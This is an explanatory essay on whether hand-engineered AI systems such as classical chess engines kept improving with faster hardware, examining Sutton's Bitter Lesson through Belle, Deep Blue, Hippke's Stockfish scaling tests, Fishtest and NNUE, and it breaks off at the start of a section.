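# Whether hand-engineered AI systems also improved with more hardware

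## The claim and how it can be tested

A hand-engineered AI system has a main structure, features or rules that people designed, even if they fitted some of its numbers to data. Examples include a chess program that scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and a weather model that steps the equations of the atmosphere forward on a grid. A learned method gets its features and evaluations mainly from training a neural network, on data or on games it plays against itself. During the 2010s, learned methods displaced engineered ones in speech and image recognition, translation and Go. A common reading of that history is that engineered methods had stalled while learned ones kept gaining from faster computers.

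The part of the claim about stalling can, in principle, be checked directly, because many of the old programs still exist and people can run them on new machines. Seven kinds of system have a record long enough to make this worthwhile: chess engines, SAT solvers (programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula), mathematical programming solvers, speech recognisers, translation systems, object detectors and weather models.

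### Sutton's essay

The best-known version of the claim is in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. He writes that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". He argues that breakthroughs then come from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

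His evidence is a set of contests. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical systems beat rivals that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later made speech recognition even less reliant on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges or for SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

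Sutton reports who won each contest but gives no performance curve for the loser. The word "plateaus" therefore rests on the outcome, and a method can lose to a faster-improving rival while still improving. He offers two reasons to expect a plateau. The first is that human knowledge tends to complicate a program until it is less able to use extra computation, which predicts that faster hardware will do little for an engineered system. The second is that researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other. But once a field moves to neural networks, this also means that few researchers are left to improve the old system, and its scores stop rising for that reason alone.

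Sutton's argument is still in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites his cases to support its premise that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven long-run progress in AI. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models in the era of large general ones, criticises both sides of the debate for mostly trading assertions and isolated demonstrations. It describes Sutton's argument as historical. Goyal and Bengio argue on the opposing side that reliable generalisation to unfamiliar situations needs built-in structure, but the review says they list candidate structures without a broad test of whether current systems already have them.

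### Search is on the winning side

A conventional chess engine has two main parts: a search that looks ahead through moves and replies, and a handcrafted evaluation that scores the positions where the search stops. Sutton praises the search and warns against the handcrafted evaluation. If such an engine gets much stronger on a faster computer, he can fairly credit the search. But the result would count against the stronger reading of his essay, that a handwritten component stops the whole system from benefiting from better hardware. The 1997 program is itself a mixed case, since Sutton grants that learning played no big role in it.

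Speech recognition is even harder to classify, because whether a method counts as "general" depends partly on what it is compared with. Hidden Markov models, which treat speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unseen states, beat rival methods in the 1970s but lost to others forty years later.

The seven cases run roughly from general search at the top of this table to built-in knowledge at the bottom.

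| System | What people designed | What computation or data adds |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | rules of inference, heuristics for choosing the next variable | search, with a new constraint recorded at each dead end |
| Mathematical programming solvers | solution algorithms, ways to simplify a problem first | search over the variables that must be whole numbers |
| Chess engines before neural evaluation | the formula that scores a position | search through moves and replies |
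| Phrase-based translation | the scheme for cutting up and reassembling sentences | phrase pairs and word statistics from large bodies of text |
| Speech recognition with Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models | sound features, the form of the model | probabilities fitted to recorded speech |
| Deformable part models for object detection | image features, the arrangement of parts | template weights fitted to labelled pictures |
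| Numerical weather prediction | physical equations, approximations for small-scale processes | finer grids, more simulation |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. The bottom row matters most for Sutton's thesis, because a weather model uses neither search nor learning in his sense and consists almost entirely of what people have discovered about the atmosphere. His essay covers chess, speech and vision, mentions language processing in one sentence, and leaves out SAT, mathematical programming and weather. Those last three are useful because he did not pick them for how they turned out.

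### How hardware reaches an engineered system

More hardware most obviously helps a hand-engineered system at run time, when the same program can do more work. A chess engine can search deeper in the time allowed, a SAT solver can try more assignments before the deadline, and a weather model can use a finer grid. An experimenter can measure this effect by running the same software on different machines.

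More hardware also lets engineers fit a fixed design to more data. A phrase-based translation system keeps the same structure when its builders train it on ten times as much text, but counting the phrases takes more storage and processing. A frozen copy of the system doesn't get this gain, because someone has to refit its parameters to the larger dataset.

The third route is development. With fast machines, a chess team can test a small change to its evaluation over thousands of games and keep the change only if it wins. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) pointed out that some of the knowledge in modern engines came from large computers that played or observed huge numbers of games and solved endgames by brute force. He wanted experimenters to exclude such knowledge or at least measure its influence, because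 otherwise their results could greatly overstate what human research had achieved. One example is the modern endgame database, which takes up 140 terabytes and seems to add about 50 rating points, according to Hippke (2021) in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

When old and new programs are compared, gains from the computing used during development appear as software improvements, even though they came partly from hardware. The gain from running old software on a new machine therefore underestimates hardware's contribution.

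### Slope, ceiling and abandonment

"Stopped improving" can mean three different things. One is that a method has a low slope, meaning its performance rises only a little with each doubling of compute or data. The method still improves, but a rival with a higher slope will eventually pass it, however far behind the rival starts.

A system that stops improving with more computing may have hit a ceiling, a level of performance that it cannot exceed however much computing it gets. In chess, perfect play is a ceiling. An object detector may have a ceiling below perfect accuracy if its hand-designed features discard information that the task needs. A ceiling can also apply to software alone. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that around half the problems in their dataset already have asymptotically optimal exact algorithms. No other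 exact algorithm for those problems can have a running time that grows more slowly with input size, though a faster computer still runs the existing ones faster.

Published scores may also go flat because people stopped working on the method and submitted no new results. In that case, the flat line is not evidence of what the method could have done.

A low slope, a ceiling and abandonment look alike on a chart of yearly best results. An experimenter can tell them apart by running one frozen version of the program at several levels of compute. Small but steady gains per doubling indicate a low slope, and gains that shrink towards zero indicate a ceiling. If the old program still improves a lot with more compute and its last serious release was ten years ago, abandonment is the more likely explanation. Sutton's word "plateaus" fits all three, but only a low slope or a ceiling would be a fault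 in the method.

### The time-leap experiment

Hardware and software usually improve together, so comparing the best system of 2000 with the best of 2020 measures their combined effect. A time-leap experiment separates the two by running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) introduced the name in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, taking the idea from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about mathematical programming. They compared new SAT solvers on a 1999 computer with old solvers on a 2019 computer. The results were close, but the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better.

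For example, a tester could run each of two chess engines on two computers and give each of the four combinations an Elo rating. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 91% of the available game points.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2000 | 2300 |
| New engine | 2400 | 3000 |

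The total gain is 1000 points. Hardware alone adds 300, taking the old engine from 2000 to 2300. Software alone adds 400, taking the old computer from 2000 to 2400. The remaining 300 points are a joint gain that appears only when the new engine runs on the new computer. If the computer is upgraded first, hardware is credited with 300 points and software with 700; if the engine is upgraded first, hardware is credited with 600 and software with 400. Both calculations are correct, but a single percentage for "the share due to hardware" doesn't show which order was used.

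Joint gain has a simple connection with slope. Suppose performance follows a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

P = b + k · log₂(compute)

Here k is the slope and b sets the height of the line. If the new computer is n doublings faster, the old engine gains k(old) · n from it and the new engine gains k(new) · n. The joint gain is the difference, (k(new) − k(old)) · n. If the new computer is about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings, the old engine gains 30 points per doubling and the new one gains 60. The missing 300 points are the extra 30 points per doubling multiplied by ten doublings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction for learned models. An innovation that raises only b helps equally at every compute budget, while one that raises k can help much more at large budgets than at small ones.

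The scale of measurement matters too. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) multiplies a hardware speed-up of about 20 by a software speed-up of about nine to get a total of about 180 for linear programming. This calculation assumes that the new software gives the same speed-up on the old and new machines.

Practical choices also affect the result. Fichte and colleagues needed test problems that suited both eras. A modern solver finished nearly every problem in one early-1990s set in under a second, while some recent competition problems were too large to run on the old computer, so the team chose a set in between. They also left out parallel solvers, because the old machine had nothing comparable, and capped memory at 512 megabytes per run. Both rules make the two computers easier to compare, but they also exclude some of what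 a 2019 computer offers. The team did not believe that anyone could completely separate the two sources of progress, because programmers write for new hardware features and the demands of modern algorithms can guide hardware design.

### Christiano's two matches

In a post offering prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment, Christiano divided chess progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He thought public information was enough to separate the first two factors, but that the third was hard to isolate. The third mattered to him because he wanted to forecast what a huge increase in software research would achieve, and he could learn little about research at a fixed level of computing from improvements that help only on larger machines.

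He proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine plays on hardware from its own period, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two are evenly matched. In the second, the new engine plays on its own hardware, and the old engine gets more compute until it catches up. Each match yields a ratio of compute instead of a difference in points. This avoids a problem Hippke had when he ran a 1990s engine against a modern one overnight. The modern engine won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is better but not by how much.

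If we make the generous assumption that each of the invented engines above keeps gaining the same number of points per doubling of computing power, the new engine in the first match is 400 points ahead and loses 60 with each halving, so it would draw level on about one hundredth of the old computer's power. In the second match, the old engine is 700 points behind and gains only 30 per doubling, so it would need more than 23 doublings beyond the new computer, or roughly ten million times its power. The same advance in software is therefore worth a factor of a hundred or a factor of ten million in hardware, depending on the level of play. If the slopes were equal, both matches would give the same ratio.

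Christiano read the first ratio as the absolute improvement on the old engine's original task, and the second as that improvement plus adaptation to new hardware. He cautioned that the first ratio understates software progress if people have stopped working on the old task. Few programmers today tune a chess engine for a 1995 computer. He would have preferred an engine from a dedicated team still working on tiny machines, but would accept whichever modern engine performed best on them. Neglect can therefore distort the new engine's score as well as the old one's.

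One commenter on the post objected that chess is a poor guide to other fields, because choosing a field with a long and consistent record selects for fields without sudden breakthroughs. The objection is fair, and using seven fields only partly answers it, since each still needs a long public record. But adaptation to scale also occurs outside chess. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared two neural network designs for language, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The models were small, and the paper extrapolates to larger scales, but the widening gap fits a difference in how fast the two designs improve with compute. Apparent software progress can therefore depend on bigger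 computers in learned methods as well as engineered ones.

It is less clear why new software would favour large machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases. This dependence on compute may be inherent to algorithms. The paper also considers a simpler explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might have found methods that made better use of small machines if compute had stayed scarce.

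## Chess engines up to 2020

Of the seven systems, a chess engine is the easiest to test at several levels of compute, because giving it less time per move imitates a slower computer. Programmers have run such tests since the late 1970s. The engines kept getting stronger with more compute, but each doubling added less as their play improved. A doubling added 200 rating points or more to a weak engine, around 60 to 80 to the grandmaster-level machines of the 1990s, and perhaps 25 to a strong engine on a modern computer.

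### How a classical engine chooses a move

A classical engine searches a tree of legal moves and replies to a set depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). Its handcrafted evaluation scores each final position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The engine then works back from those scores to the current position, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is.

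A typical position offers about 38 moves, so searching one ply (one player's move) deeper multiplies the work by 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. If a move leaves the engine's queen undefended, for example, the search can drop that move once it finds one reply that safely captures the queen, without looking at the other replies. Pruning doesn't change which move the engine chooses. The saving depends on looking at good moves first, and it disappears with the worst possible ordering (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

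If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, a search of eight plies covers about 1.7 million positions and a search of ten plies about 60 million. Searching one ply deeper in the same time therefore requires 2.6 doublings of speed.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange, counting the capture of a knight but missing the loss of a rook on the next move. Programmers fix this with a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is calm. This usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Searching four more plies can multiply the work by up to a thousand, so adding quiescence search could improve play as much as running on hardware hundreds of times faster.

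The handcrafted evaluation contains most of the human knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, recognised about 8,000 patterns, and its designers set most of the weights by hand (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). To score rooks, for example, it checked each file (column) for whether either side had a pawn there, what blocked the way, how many rooks stood on the file and how central the file was, then looked up a value for that combination. The value could also count towards an attack if the enemy king was nearby. Another rule gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might soon leave the file by capturing, and this mattered in the second game against Kasparov.

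### From match scores to ratings

Testers turn a match score into an Elo difference with a formula:

D = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the share of points the stronger side scores, with a draw counting as half a point. A score of 55% means a lead of 35 Elo points, 64% means 100 and 76% means 200. If one side wins every game, the formula gives no finite answer.

Short matches give rough ratings. Over 100 games between equal players, chance typically shifts the measured rating difference by about 35 Elo points if there are no draws, and by about 19 if 70 of the games are draws. Programmers have also long known that two versions of the same engine show a larger rating difference when they play each other than when they play a variety of opponents.

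### Belle's depth experiments

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories. In the late 1970s, Thompson played copies of Belle against each other in twenty-game matches. The copies were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, a deficit of about 240 Elo, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a deficit of about 170. In a second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played twenty games against every other.

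At shallow depths each extra ply added about 200 points, but the deeper versions fell below that trend. Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader in his write-up. In 2005 he recalled that the curve was levelling off, but that his data came from its steep part and couldn't show where it flattened. Chance alone can shift the result of a twenty-game match like these by up to about 100 points, so no single match could have settled whether the gains were shrinking. The second experiment is more reliable because it had 300 games in all.

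*Deep Blue System Overview* (1995), by Deep Blue's builders Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, confirms the basic slope of Belle's curve but reports that the tapering "did not actually happen" when faster machines appeared. Deep Thought, the machine they had built before Deep Blue, played well above the level that the curve predicted for its speed. The paper offers three possible reasons: Belle was not optimised for faster search, later programs searched promising lines more deeply than others, and programs that search deeply may need different chess knowledge in their evaluation.

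All three reasons concern software. Deep Thought was a redesigned program on faster hardware, so its success doesn't show that Belle itself would have continued along a straight line. Belle's progress could have flattened while the field kept improving, because the field's gains came from both faster machines and programs redesigned to suit them.

Hsu and colleagues note that Chess 4.5, the leading program of 1976, played more than one class (200 rating points) better on a Cyber 176 supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. The unchanged program therefore gained at least 60 points per doubling of speed.

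### The sum behind Deep Blue

The Deep Blue team also planned on about 60 Elo points per doubling of speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the team's estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. The paper's own regression across many programs and decades gives 242 points per tenfold increase, but this figure combines the effects of faster computers and better software. The rule of 200 points per ply implies 77 per doubling, although the 1995 paper rounds this up to "close to 100".

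The 1995 paper used the rule to estimate the speed a machine would need to match Kasparov. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second and was about 350 points weaker than he was. The team added 200 points to this gap because Kasparov had studied the machine's games. Making up 550 points at 200 per ply takes about three plies, which requires 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed, or about 150 million positions a second.

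Two years later Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches and won the match 3.5–2.5. The 1996 version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, had lost 4–2. The forecast was close, even though it extended a straight line three plies beyond the data.

Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is weak evidence about hardware alone. Between the two matches, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but Campbell and colleagues say they spent the vast majority of their time on the new evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and some of the new ones addressed weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Hsu describes speed as secondary to putting as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip. Six games cannot separate these causes, and Hsu did not take the resulting rating of about 2875 too seriously.

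The estimate of 60 points per doubling also refers to search speed, not the amount of hardware. When the team ran 24 chips instead of one, search became about 18 times faster in quiet positions but only about seven times faster in sharp ones. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the full 480-chip machine ran at 8% to 12% efficiency. Doubling the number of chips therefore less than doubled the useful speed.

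### Twelve halvings of Stockfish 8

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) contains the most detailed measurements of a single engine. The engine was Stockfish 8, released in 2016 and one of the strongest with a handcrafted evaluation. Hippke took its rating of 3302 from CCRL, a public rating list, where it had played at 40 moves in 15 minutes on an older AMD processor. At that setting it searched about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke's machine was about ten times faster and could do the same work in a 90-second game. Hippke then had the engine play itself with half the time, and halved the time again for each further match.

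| Positions per move (thousands) | Rating | Points lost at this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

Over the whole range, the engine gained 1,399 points from a 4,096-fold increase in compute, an average of 117 per doubling. The gains shrank as compute grew. They averaged 225 points per doubling over the first four doublings, 101 over the middle four and 24 over the last four.

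The first match lasted only 100 games, so its difference of 14 points could easily be due to chance. The same would be true of the next three losses if those matches were equally short. Together, the matches average 24 points, with a typical chance error of 10 to 17, which is clearly below the 70 points per doubling that chess programmers often quote. The gains therefore do flatten at the top, though the exact figures are unreliable.

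In the lower half, Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000, which cuts the typical chance error to between 11 and 17 points. Neighbouring losses still jump from 53 to 175 and then fall to 86, so something other than chance was affecting the results. The time limits may be the cause. If Hippke ran the whole ladder by the clock, the slowest version had about half a millisecond per move, and small delays in starting and stopping the search could have changed how well it played.

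### Why each doubling adds less

The gains from doubling shrank later for Houdini 3, a commercial engine of the same period, than for Stockfish 8. In a similar test, Houdini 3's gain fell smoothly from 303 points for the doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move to 79 for the doubling from 2 million to 4 million. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points in about the same range as that last doubling. But Houdini 3 was also the weaker player at that point, with a rating that Hippke guessed was close to 3200. Stockfish 8 gained 108 points from the doubling that raised its rating from about 3100 to 3200. The value of a doubling seems to depend more on how well an engine already plays than on how many positions it searches.

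Draws explain some of this. Most players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and strong engines draw many of their games. If the better of two engines wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, its lead is only 7 Elo points. *engine scaling* (2021), a blog post that collects forum comments, quotes a tester who expected very large machines mainly to produce more draws.

But Stockfish 8 could still be improved. In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke put Stockfish 11, which still had a handcrafted evaluation, about 150 points above Stockfish 8 at modern speed. At 24 points per doubling of speed, Stockfish 8 would have needed more than six doublings to catch up, so changes to the software could still bring gains that extra speed barely provided.

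A lack of tuning doesn't explain the flat part of the curve either. A reader of Hippke's scaling test asked whether Stockfish was simply better tuned for small amounts of compute. Hippke replied that its developers test most changes in games of about 30 seconds, because they can't play thousands of long games for each change. In games that short, Stockfish searches a few million positions per move, where the curve is already flat, and nobody tunes it for the steep part at lower amounts of compute.

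Better software can also change how much an engine gains from faster hardware. In a forum thread called *Hardware vs Software*, one poster estimates that each extra ply multiplies search time by about 40 with plain search, 6 with alpha-beta, 4 in engines of the early 1990s and 2 in engines at the time of the post. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, put Deep Blue's factor at four or five. An engine needs 2.6 doublings of speed to search another ply at a factor of six, but only one at a factor of two. Lowering the factor would therefore increase the strength gained per doubling if each ply kept its value. Another poster objects that engines reach these low factors by skipping more moves, so they play worse at a given depth.

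### A modern engine on old computers

Hippke combined the ladder with benchmarks of old processors to estimate how well Stockfish 8 would have played in earlier years. The 2020 post puts it at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor introduced in 1994. The 2021 post compared machines by how many positions Stockfish searched on them, rather than by general processor speed, and moved the date to 1997. PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so software from 2016 would have put a home computer roughly ten years ahead.

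That lead may be an underestimate, since Hippke thought running Stockfish 8 unchanged on such machines might make it a few times slower than necessary. It could also be an overestimate, because the tests didn't reduce the memory to match each old computer and, for the oldest processors, the speed matched to a given year could be off by a factor of a few.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list also supports the 2006 date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that a program on the list first exceeded the best human rating that year, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3558. The list began in 1984 with a machine rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor, so the top rating rose by about 54 points a year over 36 years, and still by about 47 a year after 2006.

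AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress between 1984 and 2018, apart from one jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary gains. Hippke considers even that jump a quirk of the Swedish list, because similar lists don't have it. This record indicates that handcrafted evaluation had not stalled, although neural engines were also competing by 2020 and may have contributed to the gains of the last few years. We also can't separate the effects of hardware and software by comparing each year's leading engines.

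Individual rating entries can be more informative when testers run a new program on an old machine. The forum thread cites one such entry, in which Rybka 1.0 was rated 2775 on a 450 MHz AMD processor, close to Kasparov's level.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested how much an old engine gains from more compute by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. A good consumer processor ran Stockfish at about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly an eightfold increase. Eight times as much compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

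CCRL, which tests many different engines, measured a gap of 379 points between the two versions, while the Stockfish team measured 631 points in its own matches between versions. The 189 points from compute are 50% of the first gap and 30% of the second, so Hippke concluded that compute explains 30–50% of progress in computer chess and better algorithms explain the rest.

The division doesn't quite support that conclusion, because matches between two versions on the same machine measure only the software gain. The hardware gain must be added, which makes the total 189 + 631 = 820 points, of which hardware supplied 23%. If CCRL also put the two versions on equal hardware, hardware's share using its figure is 189 out of 568 points, or 33%. Both totals leave out any joint gain from hardware and software, which Hippke did not measure.

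Measured in compute instead of Elo, the software advance was worth five doublings (a factor of 32), while hardware improved by three doublings (a factor of eight). Hardware therefore supplied three of the eight total doublings, or 38%. This is within Hippke's range and is probably the best single figure from the experiment.

The Elo figures are also hard to reconcile. If three doublings added 189 points, each was worth 63. Two more doublings brought Stockfish 3 level, so they would have had to add another 190 points to close the CCRL gap of 379, or 442 to close the larger gap of 631. That is 95 or 221 points per doubling, but in every other test in this section, gains shrink as compute rises. The 631 figure is clearly on a different scale from the 189, and the 379 may be as well.

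There are other reasons for caution:

- Hippke had time only for blitz games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer games would give similar results.
- Hippke recommends at least 100 games per match, which still leaves an error of tens of points.
- Much of the eightfold speed-up came from extra processor cores. A search split across many cores does some wasted work, so eight times the thinking time helps an engine more than eight times the raw speed of a new computer.
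- Stockfish 13 was no longer a fully handcrafted engine. From version 12 onwards, Stockfish scored positions with a small neural network by default.

The last of these matters most here, because some of the improvement attributed to better algorithms in the experiment came from a learned evaluation. Hardware's share of the progress of handcrafted chess engines must therefore have been larger than these figures suggest. Christiano had planned to avoid the problem by using a Stockfish version that predated the learned evaluation.

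### Engines from the 1990s on modern machines

Eight years is a short gap, and Christiano had asked for an engine from the 1990s. He and Hippke both wanted to use Fritz, but versions before 2001 couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, whose author had converted it to the modern standard. Rebel had won a world computer championship in 1992 and was among the strongest programs of its time.

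Rebel then lost all 1,000 games. On the Swedish list it was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. Hippke expected about one draw in 2,200 games with that rating gap, so losing all 1,000 would be unsurprising. The formula above predicts about three draws per 1,000 games. If a modern computer had added 400 points to Rebel's strength, the formula would predict about thirty draws, and a run with none would be very unlikely.

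Taken at face value, this suggests that Rebel gained little from hardware thousands of times faster. But ratings more than a thousand points apart depend on long chains of matches between other engines, and the formula may not be accurate for gaps that large. Rebel also ran through an adaptor that slowed it down. And since the tests used no opening book, every game began from the same position, so many of the 1,000 games may have been nearly identical.

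A 1990s engine also can't make full use of a modern computer. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke notes that almost all engines before about 1996 either couldn't use multiple processor cores or used them badly. Such an engine would need a rewritten search to benefit much from the extra cores, and it would then be a different program.

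Hippke later drew graphs comparing Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship. The graphs circulated without a full account of the method, so the results are only indicative. To win in 1995, a team with Stockfish 8 would have needed about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand. By that measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software. At the 2015 level of play, software contributed more, because extra compute could not realistically bring Fritz up to that level.

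## Stockfish before and after its neural evaluation

The tests described so far varied the computing power given to finished engines. Hardware can also improve an engine during development, and Stockfish's public test records show how. Stockfish also offers the cleanest comparison between a handcrafted evaluation and a learned one. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network that scores positions, and for a while users could run the same search with either evaluation.

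### What the programmers had written by 2020

The handcrafted evaluation was a sum of many terms. It started with material, the value of the pieces on the board, and added points for mobility, the number of useful squares each piece could reach. It penalized isolated or doubled pawns and rewarded pawns with a clear path to promotion. For king safety, the engine counted enemy attacks on the squares around the king and checked for gaps in the pawns sheltering it.

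Most terms had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blended the two according to how many pieces were left. A gap in the king's pawn shelter matters a lot while the queens are on the board and hardly at all once they are gone.

Programmers were still adding to this formula in January 2020, when they released Stockfish 11, the last version with only a handcrafted evaluation. The release notes list better scoring of king attacks and of the transition from middlegame to endgame, along with many changes to the search.

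### Fishtest

People thought of the terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but they used test games to decide which ones to keep and how to weight them. The games run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. When a programmer proposes a change, Fishtest plays the new version against the old one. In a forum thread called *Stockfish scaling*, Gary Linscott, who wrote Fishtest, explained that it tests a change first in fast games and then, if the change passes, in slower ones.

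Fishtest plays games until the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough. In its fast tests in summer 2020, these were that a change loses half an Elo point and that it gains one and a half. Fishtest calculates how many times more likely the results are if the change is a gain than if it is a loss. It accepts the change when the natural logarithm of that ratio reaches about 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. Since 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, Fishtest should accept a change that loses half a point about one time in twenty, and reject one that gains one and a half about as often.

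Gains this small take many games to detect. Quadrupling the number of games only halves the random error, and even 10,000 games leave an error of about two points. In November 2020, testing one package of new search and evaluation weights took 24,312 fast games and 88,376 slow ones, according to *Dev Builds » 20201125-2005* (2020) on NextChessMove, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish.

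At Fishtest's peak in 2019, after a volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data centre, 17,466 cores played 25,600 games a minute, or one game per core every 41 seconds. At this rate, the fast games for the November 2020 package would have taken a single core about 12 days. The slow games, which allow six times as long, would have taken about eight months. A programmer with one desktop computer in the 1990s could not have tuned an evaluation this way.

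### Progress on a fixed computer

A tester measured the effect of this work by playing 57 versions of Stockfish against each other on the same type of processor, using one core and about a minute per side. Each version played every other version 100 times, for a total of 159,600 games. The forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* gives the ratings, with Stockfish 8 set to zero and errors of about seven points.

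| Version from | Rating | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | −494 | – |
| December 2013 | −288 | 206 |
| December 2014 | −184 | 104 |
| December 2015 | −88 | 96 |
| December 2016 | 8 | 96 |

The average gain was about 125 points a year with no improvement in the playing hardware. Matches between versions of one engine exaggerate such gains, but Stockfish clearly improved. Stockfish 2.3.1, released in autumn 2012, was rated −462, so development had brought no gain in the months before Fishtest started in early 2013. Large-scale testing probably explains much of the later gain, although the project may also have attracted more programmers. One participant in the thread thought the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, and credited better testing tools across the field.

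These gains also appeared in longer games. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that versions 8, 9 and 10 together added 225 points in fast games and 235 in games six times as long.

Progress then slowed. In another tournament on the same page, version 11 rated 120 to 145 points above version 8, depending on the set of openings. The two releases were a little over three years apart, so the gain was about 40 points a year, less than half the rate of 2014 to 2016. Draws compress ratings, which could explain part of the decline, but the decline also appeared with unbalanced openings chosen to reduce draws. At fixed hardware, the handcrafted engine was approaching something like a plateau but had not reached one. All these figures also reflect changes to the search, so the evaluation itself could have improved faster or slower.

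### How NNUE scores a position

The network is an NNUE, or efficiently updatable neural network. Yu Nasu designed this type of network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it runs on an ordinary processor. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the shogi programmer Nodchip put one into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept.

The inputs to Stockfish's first network describe where the pieces stand, and the programmers added no terms for mobility or king safety. Each input stands for one combination of the square of a side's king, the kind of some other piece, and that piece's square. With 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 inputs per side. At most 30 are active at once, one for each piece on the board apart from the kings.

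Every input has 256 weights in the network's first layer. To evaluate a position from scratch, the engine adds up the weights of all the active inputs, which gives 256 totals for each side. This is most of the computation, but the engine can usually avoid it by updating the old totals. When a knight moves without capturing anything, one input becomes inactive and another becomes active, so the engine subtracts one set of 256 weights and adds another instead of summing as many as 30 sets again. A king move changes all of that side's inputs, so the engine has to recalculate that side's totals in full.

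The totals then pass through two layers of 32 numbers each, and the network produces a single score. The search uses this score exactly as it used the handcrafted one.

*Useful data* reports that when developers disabled partial updating in a 2023 version of Stockfish, the engine examined 46% fewer positions a second and lost 68 Elo points.

### Why fewer positions were enough

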